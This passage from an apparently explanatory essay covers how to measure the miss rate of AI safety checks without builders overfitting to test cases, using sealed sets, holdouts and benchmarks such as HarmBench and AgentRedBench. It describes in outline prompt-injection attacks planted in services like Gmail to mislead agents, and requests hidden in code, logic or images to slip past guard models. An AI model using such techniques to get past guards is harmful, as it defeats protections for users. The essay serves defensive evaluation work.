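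The method works because short answers that reveal little give the builders little to adapt to. The simplest version answers only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. Every answer before that is "fail", so the builders could have written down their whole sequence of variants in advance. The chance of a false pass in 20 attempts is therefore at most 20 times the chance in one, even if every attempt uses the same cases. Suppose a check passes if it misses at most two of 100 cases. A check with a true miss rate of 10% then has a 0.19% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 20 such checks passes is at most 3.9%.

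A good check with a true miss rate of only 2% would fail this stricter test about a third of the time. Adding noise also makes scores less precise. If a score already has a standard error of three points, noise with a standard deviation of three points raises the total standard error to 4.2 points, which is no more precise than an ordinary score on 50 cases.

The reusable holdout can also answer only a limited number of questions. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method for a wider range of hypotheses, the number of "bad" hypotheses that the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size. This does not mean that 100 cases allow 10,000 questions, because the square describes only the rate of growth. The guarantees need much larger sets to be useful, so a custodian with 100 cases should follow the principle but not rely on the theorem.

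The method also does not make the cases more varied. It protects an estimate for new cases from the same source, so it would not have helped with PolicyGuard's hidden prompts, which came from the same collection as the prompts its developers had worked from.

### Closed sets and public leaderboards

Public benchmarks face this problem on a larger scale, because many teams tune their defences against the same cases. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, divided 510 harmful behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing. They prohibit tuning an attack or defence on the test behaviours, or on others with the same meaning. But the test behaviours are public, so the rule relies on voluntary compliance.

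Dingeto and Leeney (2026) keep the cases in *AgentRedBench* private. The benchmark has 215 scenarios in which an attacker plants text in services such as Gmail or Salesforce to mislead an AI agent. Teams submit their guards, and the maintainers run the test. They return the overall attack success rate, with breakdowns by attack type and service family, but never the scenarios or the attack texts. An attacker model also writes new text for each run, so memorising old wording would help little.

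The breakdowns reveal more than the total does. The family for human-resources and payroll software, for instance, contains a single product, BambooHR, with 12 scenarios. Teams can also ask for the verdict on each scenario. A team that submits two versions differing by one rule could then see which scenarios the rule affected, although it still couldn't read them.

To limit the damage, the maintainers hold back about a fifth of the scenarios and never release individual verdicts on them. With each major version of the benchmark, the held-back scenarios join the ordinary closed set and new ones replace them. A guard that does much better on the ordinary scenarios than on the held-back ones has probably adapted to the benchmark. But a fifth of 215 scenarios is only 43, so at success rates near 50%, a gap smaller than about 17 percentage points could easily be chance.

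Each team can have at most three entries on the leaderboard at a time, but it can withdraw one and submit another, and the policy sets no limit on the total number of evaluations. The maintainers keep withdrawn results, so they could count a team's attempts. They also review every submission by hand, which takes days and makes submitting 20 variants in quick succession impractical.

### Attacks added after the defence

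A test can also include attacks added after the defence was finished. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, studied attacks that hide a harmful request in code, formal logic or an image, where a guard model may not recognise it. Their defence has another model transcribe and decode the input before the guard processes it. They implemented it on 31 May 2026 and added four of their eleven attacks on 16 July, so they describe those four as held out "by construction".

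They tested the defence on ten pairings of a guard with a target model. A request counted as broken if any attack in a group succeeded. By that measure, the defence gave a statistically significant improvement in eight pairings against the four later attacks, which its builders had not used, and in none against all eleven. This difference came from the type of attack rather than its date, since all four later attacks use images, while five of the seven earlier ones use text. To check this, the team looked at the two earlier image attacks alone, and the improvement was again significant in eight pairings.

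The date is also weaker evidence than it seems, because published work had described all four kinds of attack by April 2026, before the team implemented its defence. The team could not have tuned the defence on the versions it built later, but it may well have known the techniques. It also chose and built the four attacks itself instead of using new authors. A stronger version of this design would use only attacks that other people first published after the freeze.

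The harmful requests inside the attacks were a separate problem, because the team had developed its decoding instructions in pilot runs on the same benchmarks. The team therefore repeated the experiment with 100 requests that had played no part in any design decision. Of 32 comparisons between the old and new requests, two differed at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 1.6. An equivalent test of the outgoing-message check would use old tricks to hide new passwords. It can show that the builders didn't fit the check to particular passwords, but finding new weaknesses takes tricks that haven't been tried before.

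### A guardrail that keeps changing

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a guard model that the security company Sangfor updates whenever a new kind of attack gets past it. Staff collect at least 30 examples of the attack, language models use them to write about 4,000 training examples, and the company retrains the guard. The team sets the original examples aside before drawing a test set from real traffic, so none of them appear in the test set. The test set could still contain near-copies of them if one attacker sent many similar messages.

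A new version of the guard goes live if its F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, is at least 95 out of 100 on the new attack and drops by no more than five points on any earlier one. The first attempt fell short in two of the six published rounds. For example, the guard scored 92.65 on harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, then 96.65 after further training. The published result is the same 96.65 that qualified the version for release, so it isn't a fresh measurement. Luck should inflate the score only slightly with two attempts, by about 0.56 standard errors on average if the attempts were equally good and their scores independent.

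The team also tested the final version on attacks reproduced from three academic papers. It scored between one and five points lower on these than on its own test sets for the same techniques. Part of that gap may come from reuse, but the academic attacks may be harder.

This system reuses older test sets to check whether later updates have damaged what the guard learned. The classical Chinese set originally helped decide whether to release the first update, and the guard still scored 96.24 on it after the sixth update. That is good evidence that an old weakness is still fixed, but the score no longer estimates how well the guard would do against unfamiliar attacks.

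### The life of a set

A simple rule for a company with one check and one custodian is to use each sealed set to produce one published miss rate for one frozen version. The set then goes through the remaining stages in order.

| Stage | Who can read the cases | What the set is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Custodian and scorer | Nothing until the builders freeze the check |
| Scored | Custodian and scorer | The miss rate of one frozen version |
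| Opened for repair | Builders as well | Finding and fixing holes |
| Regression test | Anyone working on the check | Showing whether an old hole has reopened |
| Replaced | Custodian and scorer, for the new set | The miss rate of the next version |

The scoring run should follow its registered plan, including any limit on attempts. If the company can't afford a new set for every version, the custodian can register a fixed number of pass-or-fail attempts with a stricter threshold, as in the example above. The set stays sealed until the last attempt, and the report includes the number of attempts.

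Once the builders have opened a set, they should keep all its cases as a regression test, not just the ones the check missed. A repair can break something that used to work, as Mishra's first repair did. Keeping only the misses also distorts comparisons between versions. Version 3.2 missed all 11 of them, so almost any other version would look like an improvement, even one that missed as many attacks overall.

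AgentRedBench shows a milder form of this effect. Its developers, Dingeto and Leeney, kept only scenarios in which an attack had fully or partly succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 at least once. When they ran the final set, attacks succeeded against the same model in only 79.5% of scenarios. They therefore treat their absolute success rates as upper bounds.

When a new set arrives, the custodian should score both the old and new versions of the check on it. Suppose version 3.2 missed 14% of the old set and version 3.3 misses 6% of the new one. If version 3.2 also misses about 6% of the new set, the new cases are easier and the check has probably not improved.

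### Paying for new authors

This rule is expensive with human authors. A company might commission 500 cases at once and divide them at random into five sealed sets, to avoid recruiting people for every version. At a 10% miss rate, the estimate from each set of 100 would have a standard error of about three percentage points, compared with 1.3 for all 500 together. The spare sets would also become outdated, because they wouldn't include tricks invented after they were written.

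Replacing attack cases takes much less time when models write them. At Sangfor, an update takes about two hours of staff time and five hours for models to write the 4,000 training examples. Including retraining the guard, the whole process usually takes about 16 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. Writing 100 attack cases is a smaller job, but somebody still has to prepare the brief, protect the sealed set and settle disputes about validity. If a person spent five minutes checking each case, that alone would take more than eight hours.

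Cases that are easy to produce are not necessarily new. If the builders have repaired the check against 100 cases from one model, and the same model writes the next 100 from the same brief, many of those will probably reuse old tricks. The miss rate could then fall with every round while the check gets no better at stopping other attacks. The custodian can look for this by counting how many new cases use a trick from an opened set and reporting the miss rate on the rest separately.

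Switching to another model family may help, and people are especially useful where models write poorly. Sangfor handled 15 new threats between April and June 2026, and its automated system failed on one, an attack in a language with little training data. Ming and colleagues attribute the failure to the weakness of the models that wrote the examples. The company handed that attack to its human team.
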